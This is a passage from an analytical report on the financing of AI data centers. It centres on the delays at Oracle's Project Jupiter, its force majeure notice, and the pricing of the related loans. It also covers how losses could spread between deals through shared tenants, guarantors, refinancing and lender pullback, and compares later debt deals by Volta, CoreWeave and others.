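In August the New Mexico Supreme Court stopped the permit process and suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction, Willis (2026) reported in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*. On 1 September the judges unanimously refused to let part of the permit case resume, according to Bowling (2026) in *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*. On 17 September they rejected two challenges to the project,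 according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026), and the permit process could start again.

The fuel cells need gas as well as a permit. The Green Chile pipeline, which would supply the gas, is less than 18 miles long. But Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, reported in August that the state had refused its route twice and that the line had been delayed to February 2027. The previous date was 15 August 2026. So when Oracle's notice became public, the campus had no gas and no permit to generate electricity from it.

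In December 2025, after Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some sites for OpenAI, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told Fortune (2025) that Jupiter was a likely candidate for delay. He pointed to equipment such as large transformers, which take four to five years to arrive. The problems that came in 2026 were mostly with regulators and courts instead.

### What Oracle wants to postpone

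News of the notice broke on 24 September. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Oracle wants to delay payments if the campus does not open in 2028 as planned. If Blue Owl agrees that a force majeure event has affected the power commitments, Oracle could get a three-year delay before rent begins. It would still have to cover other costs during that time and would owe rent for the full lease term once payments began. Natarajan and colleagues add that the move might not free Oracle from any of its obligations.

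Force majeure usually helps the landlord of an unfinished building. At Jupiter, however, the Reuters source says the contract makes Oracle, the tenant, responsible for securing the power, so Oracle may need an excuse if the power is late. The same source says Oracle would keep paying Blue Owl a lower, development-stage rent until the full rent started.

The table combines the two accounts, both from unnamed people. The last column is less certain because it also relies on the report that Oracle owes rent with or without power.

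| If the power is late | Blue Owl accepts the notice | Blue Owl disputes it and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Debt costs during the delay | Oracle pays | Oracle pays |
| Rent during the delay | Lower rate, for up to three more years | Probably the full rate |
| Full rent afterwards | For the whole planned term | For the rest of the planned term |
| Oracle's right to leave | None | None |

These terms let Oracle postpone less than "a three-year delay on rent" might suggest. Oracle could postpone the difference between Blue Owl's two rates of return, which is $60 million a year, or $180 million over three years. The full rent may also include repayment of the loan principal, which Oracle could postpone too. If Jupiter's loans carry about 6.4% interest, like those for Oracle's Texas and Wisconsin sites, and the rent repaid $18 billion over 15 years in equal yearly payments of principal and interest,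 about $750 million of principal would be due in the first year.

But interest on $18 billion at 6.4% is about $1.15 billion a year, or nearly $3.5 billion over three years, and Oracle would have to keep paying it for a campus it couldn't use. In this version of Case B, the lenders end up no worse off, because the debt owed to them doesn't grow while they wait. The delay would cost Oracle the most, and Blue Owl would still earn 9%.

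Oracle also loses revenue, because OpenAI won't pay for computers that have no electricity. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader, whom Wheatley quotes, said investors were worried that Oracle would have to wait longer to record some of the billions of dollars customers have promised it. Oracle therefore has a strong reason to get the campus running, whatever happens with the notice.

### Routine paperwork or a warning

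An Oracle spokesperson called such notices "commonplace in developments of this scale" and said companies often use them to preserve their rights under a contract. The spokesperson added that a notice does not by itself mean a project is late. In a separate statement, Oracle said Jupiter remained on schedule. Blue Owl said the notice didn't change the financial commitments to the project and that the two companies were "fully aligned".

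Analysts at RBC Capital Markets disagreed that Oracle's notice was routine. In a note that Peck quotes, they took it as a sign that Oracle now saw enough risk in the project to want legal protection.

Both readings can be right. Cautious lawyers send these notices early, so Oracle's lawyers could well have insisted on one while its engineers still expected to open in 2028. But RBC's point still holds. By September the pipeline had missed its original date and the permit process had been frozen for weeks, so Oracle's view of the risk had very likely changed. The RBC note doesn't address whether Oracle will pay, and Oracle and Blue Owl agree on that question.

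The claim "fully aligned" is harder to accept at face value. If Blue Owl accepts the notice, it earns less for up to three years. It might accept it anyway to stay on good terms with a very large customer, since $60 million a year is not much to a firm of its size.

Blue Owl might also have grounds to refuse. A court order and two refusals of a pipeline route look like events outside Oracle's control. But Oracle and its partner chose to replace the power plan in April, and Blue Owl could argue that this caused some of the delay. It could also argue that a slow permit was foreseeable, because New Mexicans had been fighting the project since at least 2025. Whether either argument would work depends on the wording of the lease, which isn't public. By early December, no agreement between the companies about the notice had become public.

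The notice may be good news for some investors. Peck suggests that the big technology companies' bondholders should take comfort from any bargaining power the companies have over their data-center commitments. Johnathan Owen, who manages bond investments at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company doesn't want to make lease payments on a project that doesn't exist yet. This makes sense for Oracle's bondholders, because cash that Oracle keeps is available to repay them. The banks that lent to Jupiter, however, would like Oracle to start paying full rent as soon as possible.

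### The price of Jupiter's loans and Oracle's bonds

Jupiter's loans had lost value before anyone outside the deal knew about the notice. TMTPost's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a short Chinese news item, relays a report that banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar on 18 September. Healthy loans normally trade close to face value. The quotes were low even though the court had let the permit process resume the day before.

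A price of 90 cents on the dollar puts $18 billion of loans $1.8 billion below face value. Buyers could want that discount without expecting a default. If the loans paid 6.4% and had four years left, a buyer at that price who was repaid in full would earn about 9.5% a year. Buyers therefore wanted roughly three extra percentage points for the permit risk and any other concerns. Some of the discount may have had little to do with New Mexico, because several large banks were close to their limits on data-center loans and had reason to sell cheaply.

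Oracle's own bonds looked worse. Peck reported on 25 September that those due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. When investors want a higher return, the price of a long-dated bond falls much further than that of a short-dated one. For a bond that pays 6% a year and has 29 years left, 77 cents corresponds to a return of about 8.1%. The same rise in the required return would take only about 7 cents off a bond with four years left. Higher interest rates in general could also explain some of the fall in Oracle's bonds, so the price is not a pure measure of fear about Oracle, let alone about Jupiter.

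Credit default swaps are better for that purpose because they largely exclude the effect of general changes in interest rates. The cost of protection on Oracle's debt rose on the day of the news. Oracle's shares fell about 4%, and Peck put their loss for the year at 30%. Bonds that finance other data centers Oracle will rent also fell that morning, then recovered some of the loss by evening.

These movements add to doubts about Oracle that predate the notice. In September 2025, S&P rated Oracle only two steps above junk and warned of a possible downgrade. A year later, Peck described it as the weakest of the hyperscalers, with the lowest credit rating. A downgrade would hurt Jupiter's banks even if the power arrived on time, because Oracle is paying the debt costs and its credit will largely determine what bond investors charge to refinance the loan.

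### Gas by truck, and another delay

In October, Oracle looked for an alternative to the pipeline. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, cited a Bloomberg report that the company might truck in gas, as it had done for more than a year at a data center in Salt Lake City. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which also drew on Bloomberg.

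Besides the cost, supplying the whole campus by truck would take something like 1,000 truckloads of gas a day at full power. This assumes that the fuel cells turn about half the energy in the gas into electricity and that a truck carries around 400 million British thermal units, a typical load for compressed gas. Trucks could plausibly supply enough gas to start up the first halls, but they are a poor substitute for the pipeline, and using them wouldn't remove the need for an air permit.

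Meanwhile, the permit was becoming harder to get. On 15 October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some estimates of pollutant concentrations from the fuel cells had doubled. A few days later, Gentin's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported that work on the microgrid, the campus's own power system, had not started because the developers were waiting for the state's decision.

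Bowling (2026) reported in *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December* that the air quality permit hearing had been moved to 7 December, two weeks after the state's earlier deadline for a decision. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timeline unrealistic and reported that neither the environment department nor the hearing officer was willing to make an official decision about it.

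On 5 November the state and the developers jointly asked to postpone the hearing. Gentin (2026) noted in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the developers had never before wanted to slow the permit down, and that the buildings already on the site still had no power. Over the summer they had argued that five weeks between a hearing and a decision was too short. By that reasoning, even a hearing on 7 December would not have produced a decision before the middle of January 2027, and a later hearing would delay the decision further.

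Jupiter could still meet its 2028 date. If the developers have both the permit and the pipeline early in 2027, they will have at least ten months to install fuel cells, and they could open the campus in stages. But they have used up much of the spare time in the schedule, and Oracle's statement that the project was on schedule came before the developers asked for more time.

### What failed, what held and who has lost money

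The power supply problem in New Mexico affects one of the three elements in Hoffman's summary, the milestone-triggered payment. In this deal, that payment is full rent, and its start depends on the power supply. So far, Oracle has only reserved the right to start paying it later. Nobody has missed a milestone payment, because the opening isn't due until 2028.

None of the reports on Jupiter describes a missed payment or a bank refusing to advance money, and Oracle still has to cover the debt costs. But the banks can no longer sell the loans at face value. This matters a good deal to a bank that hoped to sell its loan and lend the money again, though it hardly matters yet to one that planned to keep it.

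Project Jupiter's insurance has neither failed nor helped. Its policies aren't public, but a typical delay policy wouldn't pay out over a refused pipeline route. Any insurer that had protected a bank against default owes nothing while the loan payments continue.

No lender or insurer has been publicly identified as recording a loss on Jupiter, but banks seldom publish results for a single loan. A bank that intends to sell a loan generally has to value it at what buyers would pay, so some of the 20 or so lenders may have written down their share without naming the project. A bank that intends to keep the loan can usually carry it near face value while the borrower is paying. The prices from 18 September were quotes, not completed sales. Any bank that sold at 90 cents on the dollar would have lost about 10 cents, less the fees it had earned.

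The episode therefore supports a fairly weak form of Hoffman's claim. Trouble with one element exposed the financial backers to a loss, though it didn't expose the insurers in the same way. The market priced in the backers' exposure well before any payment was late. The contracts absorbed more of the shock than in Case B because Oracle had agreed to cover costs that the project company would otherwise have borne.

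The banks' position could still get worse when their loan falls due. If it lasts about five years, as construction loans tend to, their $18 billion will be due around the end of 2030. But if Oracle wins a three-year delay from 2028, full rent won't start until 2031. The project company would then have to persuade bond investors to refinance a campus that had never earned its full rent, or ask the banks for more time. Either would be much easier if Oracle's credit had improved by then.

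## Whether trouble in one deal spreads to others

Jupiter's banks could lose money without harming another data center that has its permits and power. The trouble could spread to such a site in only four ways. A company that isn't paid may fail to pay someone else. Several buildings may depend on the same tenant or guarantor. Investors may demand higher interest from all similar projects. And lenders or insurers may pull back from data centers in general, so that owners of finished sites can't refinance their construction loans.

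### Unpaid debts along a chain

In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe worked out what everybody ends up paying when companies owe each other money and some of them can't pay in full. Each party pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, which includes whatever its own debtors manage to pay:

payment = min(debts owed, own cash + payments received)

Suppose A owes B $100 million but has only $60 million. B owes C $90 million, and C owes D $85 million. C has $10 million of its own cash. The table shows what happens if B has $20 million of its own cash and if it has only $10 million.

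| | B has $20 million | B has $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A pays B | $60 million of $100 million | $60 million of $100 million |
| B pays C | $80 million of $90 million | $70 million of $90 million |
| C pays D | $85 million, in full | $80 million of $85 million |

A's shortfall is $40 million in both cases, and the loss shrinks at each step. If A had paid in full, the richer B would have had $30 million left after paying C, so it absorbs $30 million of the loss and passes on $10 million, which C can cover. The poorer B passes on $20 million. C can cover only $15 million of that, and D loses the remaining $5 million.

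The same rule works for debts that run in a circle. One starts by assuming everyone pays in full, finds out who can't, reduces their payments, and repeats until no one else falls short.

The rule leaves out the cost of a default itself. If lawyers and delays used up $10 million of the richer B's money, C would receive $70 million instead of $80 million and would default too. Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a March 2026 memo that later circulated on Wall Street, predicts a lot of these costs, with creditors suing over whether a project company really owned its assets, what the chips were worth and whether lenders sold them properly. Similar disputes followed the mortgage crisis.

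In Oracle's deals, A would be OpenAI, B Oracle, C a project company and D its banks. The memo describes another chain that begins with chips. A computing firm borrows against its chips, the chips lose value, and the firm can no longer pay both its lenders and its landlord. The landlord's project company then falls behind on payments to the investors who bought its debt. According to the memo, rents for Nvidia's H100 chips had fallen by roughly 70% to 90% since 2023. CoreWeave writes off its chips over six years, but the lawyers and engineers who work on such projects generally expect them to last three or four.

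A *cross-default* clause can make the chain much more dangerous. It lets a lender treat a borrower's default on another loan as a default on its own loan. Suppose a company has five loans of $2 billion each and misses a $30 million payment on one. If all five lenders demand immediate repayment, the company has to repay $10 billion at once. Eisenberg and Noe's rule treats the amount due as fixed, but here the first missed payment increases it.

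Quinn Emanuel says most data-center loan agreements contain cross-default clauses, and gives CoreWeave as its example. A default on one CoreWeave loan could trigger defaults on the others and leave the company unable to pay rent. This risk is plausible for a company that, like CoreWeave, guarantees several loans itself. It is less plausible for a developer whose project companies borrow separately and owe each other nothing. Lenders can also waive a default, and they often have good reason to when the alternative is pushing a paying borrower into bankruptcy.

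#### When more links help

A lender can sell part of a loan to reduce its own risk, but the sale exposes more institutions to the same project. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies this trade-off in a model of banks that owe each other money. It proves that dense links make the system safer when losses are small, because many banks each absorb a little. Above a certain size of loss, the same links spread failure, and a system of loosely connected groups is more stable.

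Suppose each of ten lenders can lose $1 billion before it fails. If they share a $6 billion loss equally, each loses $600 million and survives. If they share a $20 billion loss, each loses $2 billion and all ten fail. If only two lenders had made the loans and they owed the other eight nothing, those eight would have survived.

By this standard, one failed campus looks like a small loss. About 20 banks lent Jupiter $18 billion, an average of about $900 million each. A 30% loss on those loans would cost the average bank $270 million, which would hurt a large bank but would hardly threaten it. A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study, cited by Quinn Emanuel, put banks' average exposure to AI-related industries at 0.8% of their assets. A bank with that exposure and capital equal to 10% of its assets would lose 4% of its capital if it lost half of the exposure.

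A general fall in demand for AI computing would cause large losses because it would hit many campuses in the same year. The banks' 0.8% also leaves out their loans to private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. Private credit firms now receive up to a quarter of bank loans to nonbank financial firms, compared with 1% in 2013. A bank that sells a data-center loan to a fund may therefore still be exposed to it through its lending to the fund. Large life insurers also have nearly $1 trillion in private credit.

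Some links between deals may be hard to find before a default. According to Quartz (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned in June that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly, and that they might pledge the same asset more than once. If two lenders each advance $80 million against the same $100 million of chips, each thinks its loan is well covered. If the borrower defaults and they split the chips, each gets $50 million of chips to cover an $80 million loan.

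### One tenant behind many buildings

Oracle's rent is supposed to repay the $18 billion borrowed for Jupiter, the $38 billion for the sites in Texas and Wisconsin, and about $10 billion for Abilene. A downgrade of Oracle would affect all of this debt, about $66 billion in four places, even if every building opened on time. Rogelberg (2026) put Oracle's commitments to leases that had not yet begun at $260 billion, about twice its nearly $130 billion of debt, in *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*.

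A delay at one site probably wouldn't bring down Oracle, the tenant of the others, just by making it pay interest on idle buildings. At 6.4%, interest on the whole $66 billion would be about $4.2 billion a year. That is a lot for a company whose cash flow was negative $23.7 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, but a small part of its spending. Losing OpenAI as a customer would be far worse, because its $300 billion contract averages $60 billion a year over five years, and Oracle would still owe rent on buildings meant for OpenAI.

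The risk also extends beyond Oracle. Quinn Emanuel lists OpenAI commitments of $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave, so those two and Oracle together expect $360 billion from one customer that doesn't yet make a profit. Amazon could cope without OpenAI's payments much more easily than Oracle could.

If OpenAI stopped paying, lenders to several Oracle sites could lose money in the same month, even if no site had harmed another. Trouble in one contract would have spread to many deals, and no project company could prevent that by building on time. A bank that lent to sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico still depends on one tenant.

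Blue Owl is another shared party, since it manages project companies for both Meta and Oracle. Quinn Emanuel sees a possible conflict of interest if trouble at one project company affects how Blue Owl runs the others. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have invested in the $7 billion Blue Owl fund behind several of these deals.

### Guarantors, and the comparison with AIG

A guarantor can stop losses from spreading by paying them. But if it can't pay, every deal that relied on it loses that protection at once. Google's guarantees for buildings that Fluidstack rents from former bitcoin miners already exceeded $5 billion when Quinn Emanuel wrote its memo.

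Google's conditions limit its exposure to a troubled deal at the bondholders' expense. At Lake Mariner in New York, Fluidstack can leave if construction runs more than 180 days late. Google's guarantee would then never take effect, according to the memo. Google would pay nothing, and the developer's bondholders would lose the support when they needed it.

In July, after news that Nvidia, a much larger guarantor, had promised to support OpenAI's Ohio lease, Hoffman said the comparison with the insurer AIG was right "in one respect". Before 2008, AIG made risky mortgages look safe and spread the risk through the financial system, and Hoffman thinks Nvidia, Broadcom and Google are now doing something similar for AI labs.

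But AIG failed quite differently from how Nvidia would lose money. AIG had sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities, and many of these contracts required it to hand over cash as collateral when the securities fell in price or rating agencies downgraded AIG. In September 2008 it couldn't find enough cash, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. AIG needed rescuing well before most of the securities it had insured stopped paying.

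Under the reported terms of its guarantee, Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and at most $105 billion, so a fall in bond prices alone wouldn't oblige it to send anyone cash. The guarantee also supports only one campus. If Nvidia couldn't pay, the first losses would fall on that campus's lenders and owners. AIG's customers, by contrast, included many of the world's largest banks.

In another way, Nvidia's position is worse than AIG's. As Hoffman points out, AIG could have avoided mortgages and remained an insurer, but Nvidia has to take part in the AI buildout because it sells the chips. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo, calculated an operating margin of 41% for makers of chips and equipment and minus 59% for companies making AI models and applications. Rogelberg reports Slok's argument that investors are paying for the chipmakers' profits by funding customers that lose money.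 If those investors stopped, Nvidia could lose many customers at once, not only OpenAI.

Hoffman also mentions General Electric and General Motors, whose finance arms nearly brought them down in 2008. They are a closer parallel because both companies lent to people who bought their products. Quinn Emanuel also cites Nortel and Lucent, telephone-equipment makers that lent to their customers in the late 1990s. When Nortel's customers defaulted, it lost the money it had lent and discovered that much of the demand for its equipment had depended on those loans. Nvidia has so far guaranteed OpenAI's rent instead of lending it the money, but if OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would likewise lose both money and demand for its products.

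Hoffman's verdict on whether Nvidia can carry the risk was "TBD". The limit makes the danger smaller than it looked in July, when reports mentioned a much larger sum. The AIG comparison is a useful warning about risk moving to companies that might have stayed out of a crisis, but it isn't a very good prediction of how Nvidia might fail.

### Investors who reprice similar debt

Bonds for Oracle's other data centers fell on 24 September as investors demanded higher spreads, which Peck described as "briefly blowing out". Those sites didn't need a permit from New Mexico or gas from the Green Chile pipeline, so trouble in one deal had affected the price of debt in others.

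However, investors may have been reacting to Oracle more than to data centers. They learned from the notice that Oracle saw a risk of delay and wanted to postpone payments if it could, which matters for any bond that Oracle's rent will repay. A jump in spreads on similar bonds with Meta as the tenant would be better evidence of general fear, but Peck's account covers only the Oracle-leased sites.

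Existing borrowers didn't have to pay more that day, because a bond normally keeps the interest rate it was sold with. A fall in its price hurts investors who need to sell. But if spreads stayed half a percentage point higher, a project that still had to borrow would pay another $50 million a year in interest on a new $10 billion bond.

Investors were also worried before Oracle sent its notice. Hoffman's July column mentioned a Financial Times report that credit default swaps on Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia had recently reached record prices. In January, the consultancy Oliver Wyman noted in *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* that spreads on big AI companies' bonds had widened by as much as 0.4 percentage points relative to other investment-grade bonds since September. Jupiter can't have caused either move. Spreads may rise together simply because every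 company has borrowed a great deal.

#### The Bank of England's November assessment

A much larger shock than Oracle's notice came in November. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, though prices later partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Hedge funds cutting their borrowing made the recent swings bigger.

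The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, found limited spillovers across markets and a resilient UK financial system. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) adds that spreads had widened for lower-rated borrowers linked to AI. Investors seem to have distinguished between borrowers rather than abandoned the whole industry. That would be a sensible reaction, but a developer with a weak tenant could still face higher borrowing costs.

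The Bank was more worried about what might come next. It said AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It put the hyperscalers' total debts and other commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. That total is not an estimate of losses, because it includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments. A company that has promised to buy $1 billion of chips will receive the chips, while one that has guaranteed $1 billion of rent may get nothing for its money.

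The Bank also said a more severe fall in share prices could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds. That would spread losses to people who had never invested in AI.

By the evening of 24 September, prices had partly recovered and nobody had missed a payment, so the price moves had not led to defaults. But AIG's failure began with price moves, because its contracts let counterparties demand cash when prices fell. Some loans secured by chips could lead to similar demands. Quinn Emanuel expects lenders to demand more collateral or early repayment if chips fall below the values set in loan agreements. Most leases and long-term bonds seem safer in this respect, at least until somebody has to refinance.

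### Finished sites that can't refinance

Construction loans typically last two to five years, according to Quinn Emanuel. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* says developers usually look for longer-term debt once a site is running and earning predictable rent.

Some bonds create the same problem. They fall due in three to five years with one large final payment, although the leases run for 10 to 15 years, according to a lawyer quoted in Davis Polk's *Brian Hirsch discusses 144A data center financing with Tech Capital* (2026).

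Suppose the hypothetical $10 billion data center opens on time and receives its $1.1 billion a year of rent. During the first two years it pays only interest on its $8 billion loan, which costs $480 million a year at 6%, and saves everything else. It then has $1.24 billion when the whole loan falls due:

$8 billion − $1.24 billion = $6.76 billion

If nobody will lend the other $6.76 billion, the project company defaults with a working building and a tenant that has paid every bill.

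Its banks would very likely give it more time. The rent covers the interest more than twice over, so they would gain little by seizing the building and trying to sell it when nobody wants to lend to a buyer. But the banks had planned to lend that $8 billion to someone else, so the next developer may not find a bank with room for another loan, even with a good site and a good tenant. The trouble then spreads through canceled projects, and the lenders to the finished building may never report a loss.

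#### How much has to be refinanced

According to Quinn Emanuel, lenders made about $170 billion of data-center project loans in 2025, 57% more than in 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $108 billion. If these loans last four years on average, about $108 billion falls due in 2028 and $170 billion in 2029, not counting anything borrowed since.

The memo says that the loans for Jupiter and for the Texas and Wisconsin sites all have four-year terms. Without extensions, banks would need to recover $56 billion at around the same time in 2029. If Oracle gets its delay, Jupiter's loans could come due two years before full rent begins.

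The market for bonds backed by rent from finished data centers was worth about $48 billion when Quinn Emanuel wrote, so Oracle's two packages alone, at $56 billion, would more than double it. Investors have bought very large issues in other forms, including about $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion campus, so a sale of this size may be possible, but Meta's credit is much stronger than Oracle's.

Lenders may also have counted on rent that hasn't arrived. Quinn Emanuel says many loans rely on "booked-but-not-billing" income, from tenants who have signed leases but haven't started to pay. If a building is finished late, the rent starts late too, and the developer may have to seek new debt without the payment record that bond investors want to see.

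#### Why lenders might all pull back

Private credit funds are expected to supply much of the next round of money. Morgan Stanley projected that they would provide another $800 billion for data centers over two years, according to Quinn Emanuel. BIS's short analysis *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026) lists a change in these funds' willingness to lend as one way a shock could spread, along with refinancing problems and guarantees that fall due. The funds could lend freely while things go well and stop when borrowers most need them.

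BIS's *Progress and peril* (June 2026) explained why many projects could disappoint at once. Each big technology company may think only a few winners will dominate AI, so it spends heavily to be one of them. Suppose five companies compete for profits worth $1 trillion. If each spends $150 billion, together they make $250 billion. If each spends $250 billion to stay ahead of the others, together they lose $250 billion, even if AI is as valuable as they had hoped. The BIS warned that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment.

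The BIS's own economists had been calmer in January, when Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". Private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, but these loans made up only about 5% of the average fund. Most of the funds also lock up investors' money for four to eight years, so investors can't all withdraw it in a panic, as they could from a bank that depends on short-term deposits. But the funds could still refuse to make the new loans that developers need to refinance.

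The 5% average may also hide some large exposures. Only about a fifth of the funds had lent to AI-related companies. If the average includes the funds that hadn't, AI loans make up roughly a quarter of the lending by those that had. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that AI borrowers paid almost the same spread as other private credit borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1. Share prices implied that these companies would earn extraordinary profits, so either shareholders were too optimistic or lenders underestimated the risk.

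Insurers could have a similar effect. Property policies usually run for a year, while lenders normally require cover for the life of the loan. After a very large loss at one campus, insurers might charge other campuses much more or offer them lower coverage limits. The owner of a finished, undamaged site could then struggle to meet the terms of its loan.

### What could contain a failure

The main protection against contagion is that most projects borrow separately. But Morgan Lewis' *Project Finance in the Data Center Sector* (2026) points out that lenders may rely on income from a defined portfolio of assets instead of a single asset. If a developer puts ten sites into one portfolio, rent from the healthy sites may have to cover a failing one. This makes a default less likely, but a bad enough failure would affect all ten.

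Quinn Emanuel warns that bankruptcy judges might pool the assets of a project company with those of the company behind it. An examiner reached a similar conclusion about some of Enron's special purpose vehicles, because Enron had controlled both sides of the deals. American courts rarely pool assets this way, and independent investors own most of the equity in vehicles such as Meta's. Separate companies therefore give good protection against one site's bills reaching another, but none against a shared tenant that stops paying or a market-wide halt in lending.

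The other main defense is that the richest tenants can afford a mistake. Oliver Wyman, which takes the danger of a crash seriously, accepts that cash-rich technology companies back some AI debt, which could make a downturn milder. Meta could keep paying rent on several buildings it had no use for without harming its lenders.

These companies have less spare cash than they used to. Quinn Emanuel cites forecasts that Amazon would spend up to $28 billion more than it brought in during 2026, and that free cash flow would fall by roughly 90% at Alphabet and Meta. But they could close the gap by building less, so they remain very reliable tenants for the buildings they have already leased.

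Such a cut could itself be the shock for the hyperscalers' suppliers, though. In a sentence Rogelberg quotes, the June BIS report warns that many borrowers in the supply chain "could struggle to replace lost revenue and service their debt" if the hyperscalers slowed down. The BIS singles out construction contractors, whose finances are comparatively weak. A contractor that lost its work on a Meta campus might go bankrupt halfway through a building for another developer. The spending cut that made Meta's lenders safer would then leave the other developer's lenders with an unfinished building.

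## What lenders demanded in later deals

Between September and December 2026, lenders who shared Hoffman's concern refused some deals and charged more or asked for better protection on others. Some borrowers still had little trouble raising very large sums. The table compares four large deals from those months.

| Deal | Size | Yearly cost | Whose payments repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond for a Virginia site, late September | $1.1 billion | 9.25% | CoreWeave, the tenant |
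| Volta loan, 15 October | $5 billion | More than 11% | Anthropic, Volta's customer |
| CoreWeave loan, on offer in late November | $4.3 billion | About 7.25% | Meta, CoreWeave's customer |
| SpaceX chip lease, 4 December | Up to $51.3 billion | 8.28% | SpaceX |

The 7.25% interest rate is an estimate. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) gave the rate as 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark that was probably around 4%, judging by Volta's terms.

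### Volta's loan and its credit-rating clause

Two former Brookfield executives founded Volta in 2026 to rent out AI chips. In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) took the loan's high interest rate and a provision about credit ratings as signs that lenders had become skittish. Anthropic is the Norwegian project's customer and Volta owes the debt, although DiMauro and Hoffman called the project Anthropic-backed.

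JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs first offered investors a $5 billion loan to Volta AI at 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark and a price of 97 to 98 cents on the dollar. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (2026), the banks eventually sold it at 6.5 points above the benchmark and 95 cents on the dollar. If Volta bears the whole discount, it receives $4.75 billion and owes $5 billion. The last-minute price cut accounts for $100 million to $150 million of that difference.

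The loan had no credit rating, which put off managers of collateralized loan obligations, the biggest buyers of such debt. Under the rating provision, the interest rate changes if Volta later gets certain ratings. The Business Times' source didn't specify the ratings or the size of the change, but such clauses usually lower the interest rate after a good rating and raise it after a bad one. If a bad rating added half a percentage point, Volta would pay another $25 million a year. That would partly compensate lenders for a risk they couldn't measure well when they made the loan, but Volta would owe the extra interest when its finances looked weak.

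Volta must also pay a penalty if it repays the loan early, so it can't refinance cheaply as soon as the market improves. The lenders presumably wanted this protection because they thought the market might improve.

The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (2026) raises a different worry. Anthropic's contract lasts six years, but Volta has leased the building from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer for 16 years and can't leave until year ten. The contract is worth $10 billion, or about $1.67 billion a year, and the rent averages about $290 million. Repaying $5 billion over six years at 11% would take $1.18 billion a year, so Volta's income after rent would cover the loan payments about 1.2 times:

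($1.67 billion − $0.29 billion) ÷ $1.18 billion ≈ 1.2

On that schedule, Anthropic's payments could repay the lenders in full before its contract ended, provided the site opened on time. After the contract, Volta would still owe four years of rent, about $1.2 billion, without a signed customer. That should worry its shareholders and Bitdeer more than its lenders. But the shareholders have put in fairly little. The $300 million Volta raised in August is less than 6% of the total, even if all of it goes into the Norwegian site.

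In Anthropic's June chip deal, investors accepted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion of debt that Broadcom didn't guarantee, at least 2.5 points less than the rate on Volta's loan. Like Volta's lenders, they relied on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of chips. Anthropic's credit probably hadn't worsened since June, because its revenue had been growing extremely fast. Volta's lenders probably demanded some of the extra interest because a brand-new company stood between them and Anthropic.

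### CoreWeave, with and without Meta

CoreWeave borrows so often that its loans roughly track changes in lenders' attitudes. In May, strong demand for its $3.1 billion delayed-draw loan let CoreWeave cut the spread by half a point, to 4.5 points, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. In August, it paid a spread of 5.5 points to borrow another $2.6 billion.

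Neither Hoffman's article nor Oracle's notice can explain that increase, because both came later, in September. Higher interest rates in general can't explain it either, because the spread excludes them. The August loan relied on customer contracts that were shorter than the loan, so lenders may have charged more for that reason. They also advanced only 70% of the cost of the chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so CoreWeave had to pay the rest. Repayments end in July 2031, well within the six years over which CoreWeave writes off its equipment.

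By mid-October, some of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded more than 15%, a level that usually means investors see a serious risk of default. Six weeks later, Morgan Stanley and MUFG were offering the $4.3 billion loan based on Meta's contract at less than half that rate. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) put the cost of the earlier Meta-backed loan, from March, in the mid-6% range. Although lenders had become much more worried about CoreWeave, their confidence in Meta's promise to pay apparently hadn't changed much.

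CoreWeave's Nick Robbins told The Information that capital markets "will always have money" for projects with investment-grade customers. But CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions in September to get its financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

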